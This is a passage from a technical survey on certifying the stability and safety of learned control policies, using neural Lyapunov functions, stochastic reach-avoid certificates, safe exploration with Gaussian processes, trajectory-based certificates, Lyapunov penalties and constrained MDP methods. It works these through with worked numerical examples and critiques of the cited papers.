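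- For each clause, min(1, A + B + (1 − C)). If the variables are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise.
- For each variable, min(A, 1 − A), which is zero only if A is 0 or 1.

The network outputs the sum of the first kind minus the sum of the second. The output can reach m only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so its maximum is m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly find the maximum of any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

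This is a statement about the worst case, which designers can avoid by training a network that is easy to verify, as Shi and colleagues do. They don't have that option when they must verify a network that someone else trained for performance.

Controllers that use cameras are harder still to verify. For the lidar quadrotor, a short formula gives each ray's reading from the height and tilt, so the verifier can still split boxes over eight variables. A camera would need a formula for the whole image at every state, accurate down to the lighting and the texture of the ground. Without one, the verifier would have to let every pixel vary freely, and dividing each pixel's range into ten would give 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells for a 64-by-64 greyscale image. Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work.

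### Ways round the dimension limit

A designer can break a large system into parts and certify each one separately. At ten cells per axis, two parts with four variables each need 20,000 cells in total instead of 100 million. The price is caution, because each proof has to assume the worst about the other part. Consider two coupled variables:

x′ = 0.9x + ay, y′ = 0.9y − ax

A part-by-part argument bounds |x′| by 0.9|x| + |a||y| and |y′| by 0.9|y| + |a||x|. Adding the two bounds shows that |x| + |y| shrinks at each step if |a| is below 0.1. But the couplings have opposite signs and partly cancel, so x² + y² is multiplied by exactly 0.81 + a² at each step. The system therefore converges whenever |a| is below about 0.436, and the part-by-part argument misses most of that range.

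A reduced model leaves out some variables. The lidar quadrotor's model, for example, omits horizontal position and speed. Neither affects the height, so the reduction is exact, but a drone that drifts sideways forever would still satisfy the certificate.

Most omitted variables do have some effect, which the proof must treat as a disturbance. Wei and colleagues require V to fall for every disturbance up to a known limit, which may depend on the state. As with changes to a policy after retraining, the proof can still show full convergence if the disturbance shrinks fast enough near the target, but if the disturbance stays the same size there, it can show only that the state ends up close by. Wei and colleagues stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the error limit, which must be established separately. The next section covers limits estimated from data.

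The verifier can also use tighter bounds to reduce the number of boxes. If a bound uses only a limit K on the function's rate of change, the uncertainty in the minimum over a box is Kr, where r is half the box's diagonal. If it also uses the slope at the centre and a limit H on curvature, the uncertainty is Hr². With K = H = 1 and a required accuracy of 0.01, r can be 0.1 instead of 0.01, which requires a tenth as many boxes per axis, or a millionth as many in six dimensions.

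Wei and colleagues derive limits on curvature, and on the next-higher derivative, for a class of networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a preset rate. Using these limits makes each box take longer to evaluate, and they acknowledge that these networks can represent fewer functions than unrestricted ones. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Policies trained on a reward

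All the verified controllers so far were trained directly on the certificate's conditions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no certificate, and its designer may not want to change it. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) try to build a certificate for such a policy after training.

They start from the policy's value function J, which measures progress on the reward behind it, right or wrong. Because of discounting, J may not fall at every step. So they train a second network, φ, to correct it:

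V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01|x|²

This V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, whatever the two networks compute. The designer therefore sets the target by choosing the origin, and a policy that settled somewhere else would fail the check.

Long and colleagues also relax the decrease condition. V may rise for a while, provided that a weighted average over the next M steps is below its present value:

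(w₁V(x₁) + … + w_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x)

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights are non-negative with an average of at least 1. If V were at least V(x) at all M states, the weighted average would be too, so V must be lower than V(x) at at least one of them. The same argument applies from that state, and with the usual continuity conditions V goes to zero.

For example, suppose a system with two state variables moves from (a, b) to (√3·b, 0), and let V be the squared distance from the origin. Starting from (0, 1), V goes from 1 to 3 and then to 0. The ordinary condition fails at the first step. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average is (0.4 × 3 + 1.6 × 0)/2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the two-step condition holds.

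The evidence for policies trained on a reward comes from sampling. Long and colleagues tested pendulum swing-up policies from three reinforcement learning algorithms and cart-pole policies from two of them, leaving out the third because its cart-pole policy failed from some starting states. They used M = 15 for the pendulum and M = 20 for the cart-pole, and another network chose the weights at each state. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole, outside a small ball around the target.

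If the test states are independent random draws, 10,000 passes show with 95% confidence that violations occupy less than about 0.03% of the region, and a million passes lower this bound to 0.0003%. That is good evidence that violations are rare, but a region that small could still contain a cycle that the policy never leaves. The paper says that the method "successfully certifies" these policies, which claims more than a sampled check supports. It acknowledges that formally verifying such policies together with learned certificates and weights is still computationally challenging.

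The controllers they formally verified with α,β-CROWN were small and trained together with V, much as Yang and colleagues had done. These had at most six state variables, fixed weights, and M no larger than 3. Going from one step to three roughly doubled the volume of the pendulum's certified set, from 43 to 90, but added only about 10% for the planar quadrotor. Verification also took longer, because the program had to bound every intermediate state.

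They also proved that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, adding a suitable quadratic term to the value function gives a valid certificate if the discount factor γ is high enough. For x′ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal policy converges whenever γ is above 1/3. The one-step recipe certifies it only above 0.81, and the two-step recipe above 0.62. Adding more steps brings the threshold closer to 1/3.

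This example makes ordinary one-step certificates look weaker than they are. At γ = 0.5 the policy gives x′ ≈ 0.72x, so x² falls by about 48% at every step and is a valid one-step certificate. The extra steps compensate for a conservative method of constructing the certificate.

The relaxed condition weakens the safety guarantee because the state can temporarily leave the certified set, which a one-step certificate never allows. In the three-step pendulum, the first weight is 0.3, so the condition allows V to rise almost tenfold in one step. The verifier still checks that every intermediate state stays inside the surrounding box, so safety is guaranteed if all forbidden states lie outside the box, not just outside the certified set.

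### When the checking goes wrong

A computer-checked proof can be wrong if the program checks the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found such an error in the code for Wu and colleagues' *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023). For a planar aircraft with six state variables, the verifier was supposed to cover every state whose largest coordinate was between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value, which leaves out only a tiny box around the target. The code instead applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate, so it skipped every state in which any coordinate was within 0.1 of zero, including every state in which the aircraft was level.

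In six dimensions, the verifier skipped 47% of the box, so a simple test on random states would have exposed the error at once. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, and Yang and colleagues report that training on this system then failed. Shi and colleagues' method later succeeded on it.

Tolerances can also cause a program to miss violations. Wei and colleagues' program reports success once it has computed the minimum to within δ and found no definite violation, so the true minimum could still be as low as −δ. The designer can guard against this by having the program prove the condition with a margin of δ. The tolerance in dReal can instead cause a false alarm, but when dReal reports that no violation exists, the report is exact. Rounding poses a similar risk in any program that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, since a bound of −10⁻¹⁷ may come out as zero unless the program always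 rounds downwards.

The time step is also part of the system that the verifier checks. Shi and colleagues' planar quadrotor moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, and the one in Long and colleagues' experiments in steps of 0.05 seconds. For a proof, these are different systems, so the volumes of their certified sets are not comparable, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other.

Finally, the verifier checks only an inequality. People still have to prove that the inequality implies stability, and they can make mistakes. For example, an appendix by Long and colleagues gives a formula for turning a multi-step certificate into an ordinary one. For M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the formula adds to V(x) the value of V at the next state multiplied by a factor below 0.2. In the example where V goes from 1 to 3 to 0, a factor of 0.1 gives 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 at the first step and 3 + 0 = 3 at the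 next, so the supposed Lyapunov function rises.

A factor of 0.8 works. The function W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁) goes from 3.4 to 3 to 0. In general, it changes by 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) − V(x) at each step, which is negative by the two-step condition. The error does not undermine the formally verified results, which rely on a separate theorem. The corrected function also recovers some of the lost safety, because the state never leaves a set W ≤ c that lies entirely inside the verified region.

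## Guarantees for random dynamics and dynamics learned from data

A verifier can prove that V decreases at every step only if the model gives the next state exactly. Real machines are subject to wind gusts, sensor noise and unmeasured friction. If the designer knows the probabilities of these disturbances, a certificate can still bound the chance of failure. A designer who has only data needs a further assumption about untried states and actions.

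### Certificates that fall on average

Add noise to the system x′ = 0.9x:

x′ = 0.9x + w

Here w has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. V = x² no longer falls at every step, since from x = 0 it can only rise. No bounded set is invariant either, because the noise has no upper limit and a long enough run will include a streak of it that carries the state past any given bound. The designer must accept a weaker property, such as reaching a target before an accident.

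The proof of such a property uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given its history, is never more than its present value. An example is a gambler's money in a casino where every game is fair or favours the house. If the gambler starts with at most 1 euro and can't borrow, the probability of ever holding β euros is at most 1/β:

1. Let the gambler stop playing on reaching β. Stopping gives no advantage, so the expected holding at any later time is still at most 1.
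2. Let q be the probability that the gambler has stopped by step n. The expected holding at step n is then at least qβ, because it is at least β in those cases and never negative in the others.
3. So qβ is at most 1, and q is at most 1/β. This holds for every n, and therefore for a run of any length.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, build a certificate on this argument. It is a function V with four properties:

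- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every forbidden state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most β, the expected next value of V is at most V − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

The system then reaches the target without first entering a forbidden state with probability at least 1 − 1/β. We can prove this by stopping the process when it reaches the target or when V reaches β. Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. Since V starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε, so the process is certain to stop. By the casino argument, the probability that it stops because V reached β is at most 1/β. Otherwise it reaches the target without entering a forbidden state, because V is at least β at every forbidden state.

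The strength of the guarantee depends on V. Suppose a robot on a line of numbered positions moves one place towards 0 with probability 0.6 and one place away with probability 0.4 at each step. It starts at 5, the target is 0, and position 10 is forbidden. V = x/5 has all four properties with β = 2, which guarantees success with probability at least 50%. V = 1.49^(x−5) has them with β ≈ 7.3, which raises the guarantee to 86%. The exact probability is 88%.

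The guarantee ends when the system arrives. Unlike a Lyapunov function, this certificate doesn't show that the state then stays near the target.

If only safety matters, the designer can drop the target and set ε = 0, and 1/β then bounds the chance of ever entering a forbidden state. No useful V of this kind exists for x′ = 0.9x + w, because the state eventually crosses every limit. But the designer can instead allow V to rise by up to c per step on average, and the chance of V reaching β within N steps is then at most (V(start) + cN)/β. With V = x² and c = 0.01, the chance of getting from 0 to a distance of 2 within 100 steps is at most 1/4. The real chance is far below one in a billion, so x² gives a valid but very loose bound here.

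The argument also works in continuous time, where noise adds a term to the expected rate of change of V. Suppose the controller makes the state x decay at a rate equal to x, and noise adds variance s² per unit of time. Then V = x² changes at an expected rate of −2x² + s², so it falls on average only when |x| is greater than s/√2. Closer to the target, noise increases x² faster than the controller reduces it.

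### Probabilities for three simulated tasks

Žikelić and colleagues train a policy and V together against counterexamples, as in the previous section. Their verifier must bound the expected value of V, which has no simple formula because V is a neural network. It divides the range of the noise into intervals, bounds V on each, and weights each bound by the probability of its interval. It does this at the points of a grid of states and adds a safety margin to cover the states in between. The designer must know the dynamics and the noise distribution.

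They compared this with a simpler method that trains V only to prove arrival at the target, then calculates which β it provides. The table gives the highest probability proved with each method.

| Task | V trained for arrival only | V trained for arrival and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two state variables | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Steering between two obstacles | none | 90.4% |

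These are lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often. Still, a 93.3% guarantee per run guarantees only a 50% chance that ten independent runs all succeed. Higher probabilities are harder to prove because they require a larger β. A guarantee of 93.3% requires β ≈ 15, while 99.99% requires β = 10,000. V must rise from 1 to β between the starting states and the forbidden ones, and a steeper V requires either a larger margin to cover the states between grid points or a finer grid.

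In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues briefly trained policies on a reward of +1 in the target and −1 in a forbidden state, which describes the task correctly. They then tried to certify these policies without changing them, and failed on all three tasks. When the program could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacles, but still nothing for the pendulum. These results show that a correct reward isn't enough to make a policy certifiable, although a policy that the search fails to certify may still be safe.

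### When the motor is stronger than the model

All these probabilities assume that the model is right. The safety filter that keeps x below 1 shows what an error in the model can do. The filter allows actions up to 2h, where h = 1 − x is the remaining margin, and the designer derived this rule from x′ = x + 0.1u. Suppose the real system is x′ = x + bu. The policy with the mistaken reward always proposes 10, so near the limit the filter applies u = 2h, and the next margin is

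h′ = h − b × 2h = (1 − 2b)h

With b = 0.1 the margin shrinks to 0.8h, as planned. With b = 0.3 it shrinks to 0.4h, which is faster but still safe. With b = 0.5 the state lands exactly on the limit, and with any larger b it crosses the limit on the first step. For example, if b = 0.6, the state goes from 0 to 1.2.

The filter therefore tolerates a motor up to five times as strong as the model's. This tolerance comes from γ, which was 0.2. In general, the filter allows actions up to 10γh, and the system is safe if b is at most 0.1/γ. With γ = 1, the state can reach the limit in one step, and the filter tolerates no excess strength. With γ = 0.05, the filter tolerates b up to 2, but it also slows the system down when approaching the limit would be useful.

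A designer who knows only that b is positive and at most 0.3 can allow actions up to 0.2h/0.3, or about 0.67h. The margin is then at least 0.8h for every b in that range. This guarantee depends on knowing the sign of b. If a technician wires the motor backwards, so that b = −0.1, the filter accepts a proposed action of −10 every time, and the state rises by 1 per step.

Errors in the reward make errors in the model more dangerous. A policy trained on the true reward, −x², would keep the state near 0, where the system is safe even if b = 0.6. The mistaken reward makes the policy push against the filter at every step, so safety depends entirely on the accuracy of the model at the limit.

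### Learning the dynamics from inside the certified region

Measurements can replace a guess about b, but taking them can be dangerous. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* describes an algorithm that learns the dynamics while keeping the system, with high probability, in states from which it can still recover. The algorithm starts with a policy that the designer already knows works in some small region.

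A simple case shows how data from a safe region can certify states outside it. Suppose the system is x′ = x + 0.1u + g(x), where g is an unknown force, and the policy is u = −x. Consider only positive states. The designer knows that the policy works up to x = 0.5 and that g changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. The state moves towards the target wherever g(x) is less than 0.1x.

The system visits 0.5, and a measurement there gives g = 0.01. For x above 0.5, g(x) can be at most 0.01 + 0.2(x − 0.5), which stays below 0.1x until x = 0.9. One measurement has extended the certified region from 0.5 to 0.9, including many states that the system has never visited. If a measurement just below 0.9 gives g = 0.03, the certified region extends to about 1.5.

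The algorithm replaces the limit on the slope of g with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ for each state and action. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from them. The safety proof rests on one assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f satisfy

|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ zσ(x, u)

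for every state, every action and every stage of learning, where z is a suitable multiplier. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, its next value is then at most V(μ) + Lzσ. The algorithm requires this worst case to be below the present V throughout the set V ≤ c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real system then converges from every state in that set.

Because the program checks only a grid of states, it adds a margin to cover the states between them, and this margin can make the check fail even where V decreases. For example, let x′ = x + 0.1u with u = −x and V = |x|. If every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, the paper's formula gives a margin of 0.03. Since |x| falls by only 0.1|x| per step, the check fails for every state within 0.3 of the target, even if the model is perfect. If model uncertainty adds a term Lzσ of 0.05, the check fails within 0.8. More data can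 shrink this term, but only a finer grid can shrink the 0.03. Close to the target, the algorithm therefore relies on what the designer knew about the starting policy.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It updates the policy and computes the largest set V ≤ c that passes the check.
2. Among the states and actions whose worst-case next state stays in this set, it picks the one with the most uncertain outcome.
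3. It steers the system there with the current policy, tries the action, and adds the result to the data.

The trial action may briefly raise V, provided the next state stays in the set. The paper proves that an idealised version of the method eventually certifies a region at least as large as the one a learner could certify if it knew each next value of V in the safe set to within a small error. The proof assumes that the system can reach every state in the certified region, and that the unknown dynamics meet further conditions.

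These further conditions require the designer to know a lot in advance. The formula for z includes a bound B on how irregular the unknown part of the dynamics can be, much as 0.2 bounded the slope of g. No finite set of measurements can confirm B, because the force might have a narrow spike between two measurements. If the designer sets B too low, the proof looks the same but doesn't hold for the machine.

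In the paper's experiment, the learner controlled a simulated pendulum using a prior model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But the theoretical confidence intervals were so wide that the experiment used intervals of two standard deviations (z = 2) instead. The paper acknowledges that this gives a high probability of decrease at each state separately, but not at every state simultaneously. If prediction errors are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. If the errors at 100 states were also independent, all 100 intervals would contain their true values only about 1% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so the real probability is higher, but it can't be obtained from the theorem.

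This approach's error bound covers every action, including those the present policy never takes, so the designer can check a new policy against existing data before running it. If the new policy has a smaller certified region, the designer can keep the old one. A wrong cost function doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the algorithm computes the region after optimising the policy. The cost function may still affect the size of the region, and the designer still has to choose the right target.

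### Certificates fitted to trajectories

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) learn a certificate V without a dynamics model. They record n trajectories from randomly chosen starting states and look for a V that decreases, with some margin, along all of them. They then bound the probability that a new trajectory, with its starting state chosen the same way, violates the decrease condition at any point. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to k/n, where k is the number of adjustable parameters in V, so doubling the data roughly halves the bound.

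A bound on the share of failing trajectories is much weaker than a proof about every trajectory. For example, the cubic system x′ = x + 0.1(u + x³) with u = −x diverges from any start with |x| > 1. If starting states are drawn uniformly between −1.01 and 1.01, about 1% of them diverge. A sample of 100 trajectories has a 37% chance of including none of these, and V = x² then falls along every sampled trajectory.

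If the designer chose V before seeing the data, 100 clean trajectories show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of starts fail. This is correct even though the system diverges from 1% of its starts. If the designer fitted V to the same trajectories, they are weaker evidence, because a flexible V can fit almost any data. The bound includes k to account for this.

Boffi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot, using a hand-tuned controller that returns it to a standing position after a random push. They fitted V to 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 new ones. A trajectory contained a violation if V failed to decrease as required at any of 199 steps, whether or not the robot fell over. Over 30 repetitions, the median upper bound on the violation rate was 1.11%, with 99% confidence, which implies that about 80 of the test trajectories contained a violation.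 When they instead set aside a tenth of the training data for testing, the bound was 1.99%. If the true rate were 1.11%, there would be a 67% chance that at least one of a hundred pushes produced a trajectory without a valid certificate.

If the system is also *incrementally stable*, meaning that trajectories that start close together stay close together, a small failure rate implies something about every start. Failing starts that fill only a small volume can't contain a large ball, so every failing start has a good one nearby. The failing trajectory stays close to the good one, which limits how badly it can fail. Boffi and colleagues use this to prove that V falls everywhere outside a small ball around the target, except for starts close to the edge of the sampled region.

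In high dimensions, however, a small volume can contain a wide ball. If the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 and 1% of them fail, the failing set could contain a ball of this radius:

| State variables | Largest possible ball of failing starts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.68 |

To reduce the radius to 0.1 with 12 variables, the failure rate would have to be one in a trillion. Boffi and colleagues note that this exponential growth in the data required is unavoidable without more structure. Incremental stability is also stronger than the stability that V is meant to prove, so a designer who is unsure whether the system is stable has little reason to assume that it is incrementally stable.

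### Why retraining breaks the sampling assumption

The sampling argument requires the new trajectory to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but after retraining, the same starting states lead to different trajectories.

In the cubic example, suppose the designer adds a penalty for control effort to the reward, and training weakens the policy from u = −x to u = −0.5x. Each step now multiplies the state by 0.95 + 0.1x², so the system diverges from every start farther than 0.71 from the origin, which is 30% of the starts. The bound computed from the old data, that fewer than 3% of starts fail with 95% confidence, is still valid for the original policy but does not apply to the new one.

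The designer can record fresh trajectories after each round of retraining, but this means running the new policy before it has a certificate. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that can hurt people. The designer must also keep these trajectories out of training, which could overfit to them.

Repeated testing also requires a stricter standard for each test. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that it should reject, the chance of at least one such error over 20 rounds can reach 64%. The designer can keep the total below 5% by limiting the error probability for version j to 0.05/(j(j + 1)). The amount of data needed grows slowly with j. To show that fewer than 3% of starts fail, a single test needs 99 trajectories without a failure, and the twentieth version needs 297.

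### Certifying where a distribution settles

The state of a noisy system may never settle, but its probability distribution can. For x′ = 0.9x + w, let m be the mean of the state over many independent runs and v its variance. If the state starts out normally distributed, it remains so, and these two numbers describe its distribution completely. They follow exact rules:

m′ = 0.9m, v′ = 0.81v + 0.01

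The mean m goes to 0 and the variance v to 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053. The function m² + (v − 0.053)² falls at every step until m and v reach these values, so it is an ordinary Lyapunov function for the distribution. Once the distribution has settled, x is above 1 about once in 150,000 steps. The certificate therefore gives the frequency with which the system crosses the limit, but no certificate could show that it never does.

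*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for learned policies. The designer chooses a target distribution, and the policy acts on an estimate of the current distribution. Shen, Wang and colleagues point out that a steady average cost does not imply a steady distribution. If x′ = −x, for example, the average of x² never changes, but any distribution that is not symmetric about zero becomes its mirror image at every step.

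They also prove that a decrease condition computed with an approximate model carries over to the true system, with a correction for the errors. Let V be a Lyapunov function for the true system and V̂ the learner's estimate of it. Suppose that V̂ falls by at least d at each step of the approximate model, that V̂ differs from V by at most Δ₁, and that replacing the model's next step with the real one changes V by at most Δ₂. Then

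V(real next) ≤ V(model's next) + Δ₂
≤ V̂(model's next) + Δ₁ + Δ₂
≤ V̂(now) − d + Δ₁ + Δ₂
≤ V(now) − d + 2Δ₁ + Δ₂

So V falls on the real system wherever d is greater than 2Δ₁ + Δ₂. As with a disturbance of fixed size, a fixed error makes the proof fail near the target, where d shrinks to zero. The argument in these four lines doesn't depend on distributions, so it also applies to ordinary states.

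Shen and colleagues computed the errors for a system with one state variable and normally distributed noise. The target distribution had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The learner had to estimate each distribution from samples and then learn how an action changes it. In the table, distance combines the errors in the mean and the standard deviation.

| Recorded transitions between distributions | Samples per distribution | V provably falls beyond this distance | Distance at which the system settled |
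|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | no certificate | 0.032 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.3 | 0.0042 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.86 | 0.0010 |
| 800 | 3,200 | 0.52 | 0.0009 |

With the most data, the system settled more than 500 times closer to the target than the certificate guaranteed. The system is not even guaranteed to stay within 0.52 of the target, because V may rise inside that region. The bounds that Shen and colleagues prove for V imply that the distance can grow again to at most about 0.83.

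The example also relies on information that a real designer would lack. Shen and colleagues calculated Δ₁ and Δ₂ from the true model, and every distribution in the example is exactly normal. The theorem assumes that the error limits are given and that the distribution never leaves the region where they hold. It also covers only a fixed policy, and Shen and colleagues say that stability during updates and exploration needs separate analysis.

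Shen and colleagues tried the approach without a certificate on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with a speed limit. The standard reward depends on speed but not posture, and some of the policies trained on it ran upside down. They therefore included the pitch of the torso in the target distribution as well as the speed. Their best policy broke the speed limit in about 1 step per 1,000, compared with 7 for a standard method that also penalised speeding. They did not compute the error limits for this robot, so there is no guarantee about the long-run distribution of its speed.

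## Training experiments with Lyapunov terms and penalties

Most learned policies that borrow from Lyapunov theory, like the one for Shen and colleagues' running robot, have no certificate. Their training objective encourages stable or safe behaviour, and only experiments can show how much difference this makes. The result also depends on the objective's reward term, which may be wrong.

### Putting a price on violations

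A typical training program minimises

loss = −(expected return) + λ × average of max( V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0 )

The average is over sampled states x and their next states x′. The weight λ sets how much reward a policy must gain to offset one unit of violation.

With any finite penalty weight λ, training can still favour a violation that gains enough reward. With λ = 1, a policy that incurs a violation of 3 to gain a reward of 5 lowers its loss by 2, so training favours it. With λ = 2, that policy would raise its loss by 1, but one that gains a reward of 7 from the same violation would lower its loss by 1.

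In the system x′ = x + 0.1u with the mistaken reward x, V = x² and κ = 0.19, a policy that holds the state at x receives a reward of x per step and violates the decrease condition by 0.19x². With penalty weight λ, its net score per step is x − 0.19λx². This is highest at x = 2.63/λ, and no other policy has a better long-run average. With λ = 1, the best policy therefore violates the condition at every step, receiving a reward of 2.63 and a penalty of 1.32. A larger λ moves the resting point closer to 0, but no finite λ moves it to 0.

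The penalty at least limits the harm here, because it grows faster than the mistaken reward. If the mistaken reward were x², the net score would be (1 − 0.19λ)x², and the best policy would drive the state to infinity unless λ were above 5.3, in which case it would bring the state to 0. The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the error in the reward can be in order to choose λ.

Some programs adjust λ during training with the *Lagrangian method*, raising it while the average violation exceeds a tolerance and lowering it otherwise. In the first example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the state to rest at 0.23, and holding it there requires λ = 11.5. If the program caps λ at 10, the state rests at 0.26 and the violation stays above the tolerance.

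The average violation can also be small when the system diverges from some states. For the system with the cubic term, x′ = x + 0.1(u + x³), with u = −x, V = x² and κ = 0.01, the average violation over states sampled evenly between −1.05 and 1.05 is 0.0011, only 0.3% of the average of V. Yet the system diverges from about 5% of the sampled states, those farther than 1 from the target. The penalty is small at these states because it measures a single step and the state moves away slowly at first. Starting from x = 1.05, V rises by 2% in the first step, but x passes 2 on the thirteenth.

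*LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) penalises the average of only the worst violations in each batch of samples. In the cubic example, the worst 5% of states have an average violation of 0.021, about 18 times the average over all states, so training would push much harder to reduce these violations. Regions with no samples still contribute nothing to the penalty.

If the program also trains V, it can reduce the penalty without changing the motion, since halving V halves every violation. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, discourage this by requiring V to fall at some minimum rate during training. Their training loss can't reach zero, because V can't fall any further at the target, so they propose to check stability with a second loss that omits the minimum rate. But setting V = 0 everywhere makes the second loss zero, so a loss of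 zero doesn't establish stability, even if the samples cover every state.

### A budget for expected costs

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses a Lyapunov function to constrain training instead of penalising violations. The setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which has two kinds of cost. The agent tries to minimise the expected total of the first, c, which acts as a negative reward, while the expected total of the second, d, must not exceed a limit d₀. In the experiments, d counts collisions with obstacles.

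The method starts from a safe *baseline policy*, one whose expected total of d is already within the limit. It then needs a function L that is never negative, is zero when the episode ends, is at most d₀ at the starting state, and satisfies

L(x) ≥ d(x) + average of L(next state)

at every other state when the baseline policy acts. L does not measure distance from a target, as V does. It works like a budget that must cover the present cost and, on average, the budget needed from the next state onwards.

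Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality at every state is also safe:

1. At the start, L(x₀) is at least the first cost plus the average of L one step later.
2. The same holds one step later, so L(x₀) is at least the first two expected costs plus the average of L two steps later.
3. Continuing to the end of the episode, where L is zero, L(x₀) is at least the expected total of d. Since L(x₀) is at most d₀, the policy is within the limit.

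Setting L to the baseline's expected future cost leaves no room to use the rest of the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore add an *auxiliary cost* ε to d at every step before computing L. They make ε as large as possible while keeping L(x₀) within d₀. If ε is the same in every state, it equals the unused part of the limit divided by the expected length of the episode. For example, if the baseline averages 1 collision over 40 steps and the limit is 5, then ε = (5 − 1)/40 = 0.1.

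Let Q_L(x, a) be the budget needed if the agent takes action a in state x and the baseline policy takes over afterwards. The condition on a new policy π then becomes

sum over actions of (π(a|x) − π_baseline(a|x)) × Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε

Suppose the baseline takes a detour around an obstacle, and a shortcut would hit the obstacle but save five steps. The collision adds 1 to the budget needed, and the five steps saved subtract 5 × 0.1, so Q_L is 0.5 higher for the shortcut. The new policy may take the shortcut with probability up to 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

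Each constraint involves a single state and is linear in the action probabilities, so a standard linear program can find the best permitted policy state by state. That policy becomes the next baseline, and the procedure repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that every policy in the sequence is within the limit and that the cost c never increases. They can guarantee that the procedure finds the best possible policy only if the baseline is already close to it, which is hard to check without knowing the best policy.

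The cost c appears in neither L nor the constraint, so the limit holds for any reward, including a wrong one. This guarantee is much stronger than what a penalty with a fixed weight provides. But if the designer mistakenly rewarded collisions, training would tend to use up the budget, causing an average of up to five collisions per episode where a better reward might have led to none.

The guarantee applies to the expected value of d as the designer defined it. A policy that collides 50 times in one episode out of ten and never in the others has the same average as one that collides five times in every episode. If d counts only collisions with obstacles marked on a map, the guarantee does not cover collisions with anything else.

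### Results in the gridworld

The test problem is a grid of 25 by 25 squares. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the destination and loses 1 for each move. With probability 5%, it moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. It can pass through obstacles, but each hit adds 1 to d. In the standard setting, obstacles fill 30% of the grid, the limit is 5 hits, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Chow and colleagues averaged their results over 20 trials.

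In the first experiments, the algorithms had the exact probabilities of every move, and the density of obstacles varied. The main algorithm, safe policy iteration, and a variant, safe value iteration, stayed within the limit at every density. Safe policy iteration also performed well throughout, but numerical problems reduced safe value iteration's reward as obstacles became more common. Two older methods that replace the limit with a stricter condition were safe but barely improved on the baseline. The Lagrangian method was usually near-optimal but began to break the limit at higher densities.

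In a second set of experiments, the programs had to learn from experience, using either the agent's position or a picture of the grid. The Lyapunov methods reached rewards close to those of unconstrained learners in some settings. Once these methods had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often got lower rewards and was more likely to break the limit during training, even after an extensive search for the best λ.

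These experiments began with a random baseline policy to make the task harder. The proof requires a safe baseline, so it did not cover the early part of training. The later policies stayed safe, but the proof did not cover them either, because neural networks estimated the budget and represented the policy.

Small errors at each state can add up over an episode. If a new policy violates the budget condition by at most e at every state, then by the same three-step argument its expected total of d is at most d₀ plus e times the expected number of steps. With e = 0.05 and 100 expected steps, a limit of 5 becomes 10. But e is the largest error over all states, which sampling cannot establish.

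Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to robots, whose states and actions vary continuously. This creates infinitely many constraints, one for each state, which the algorithms approximate with linear ones. One version corrects the policy's parameters after each update, and the other adds a final layer to the policy that corrects each action, much as a safety filter does.

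They claim safety throughout training only on the assumption that the networks make no errors. To allow for these errors, they add a safeguard update that reduces the constraint cost, and claim "near-constraint satisfaction". In simulated tasks, their methods balanced reward and constraint cost better than the Lagrangian method and an earlier algorithm, constrained policy optimization.

### Later methods

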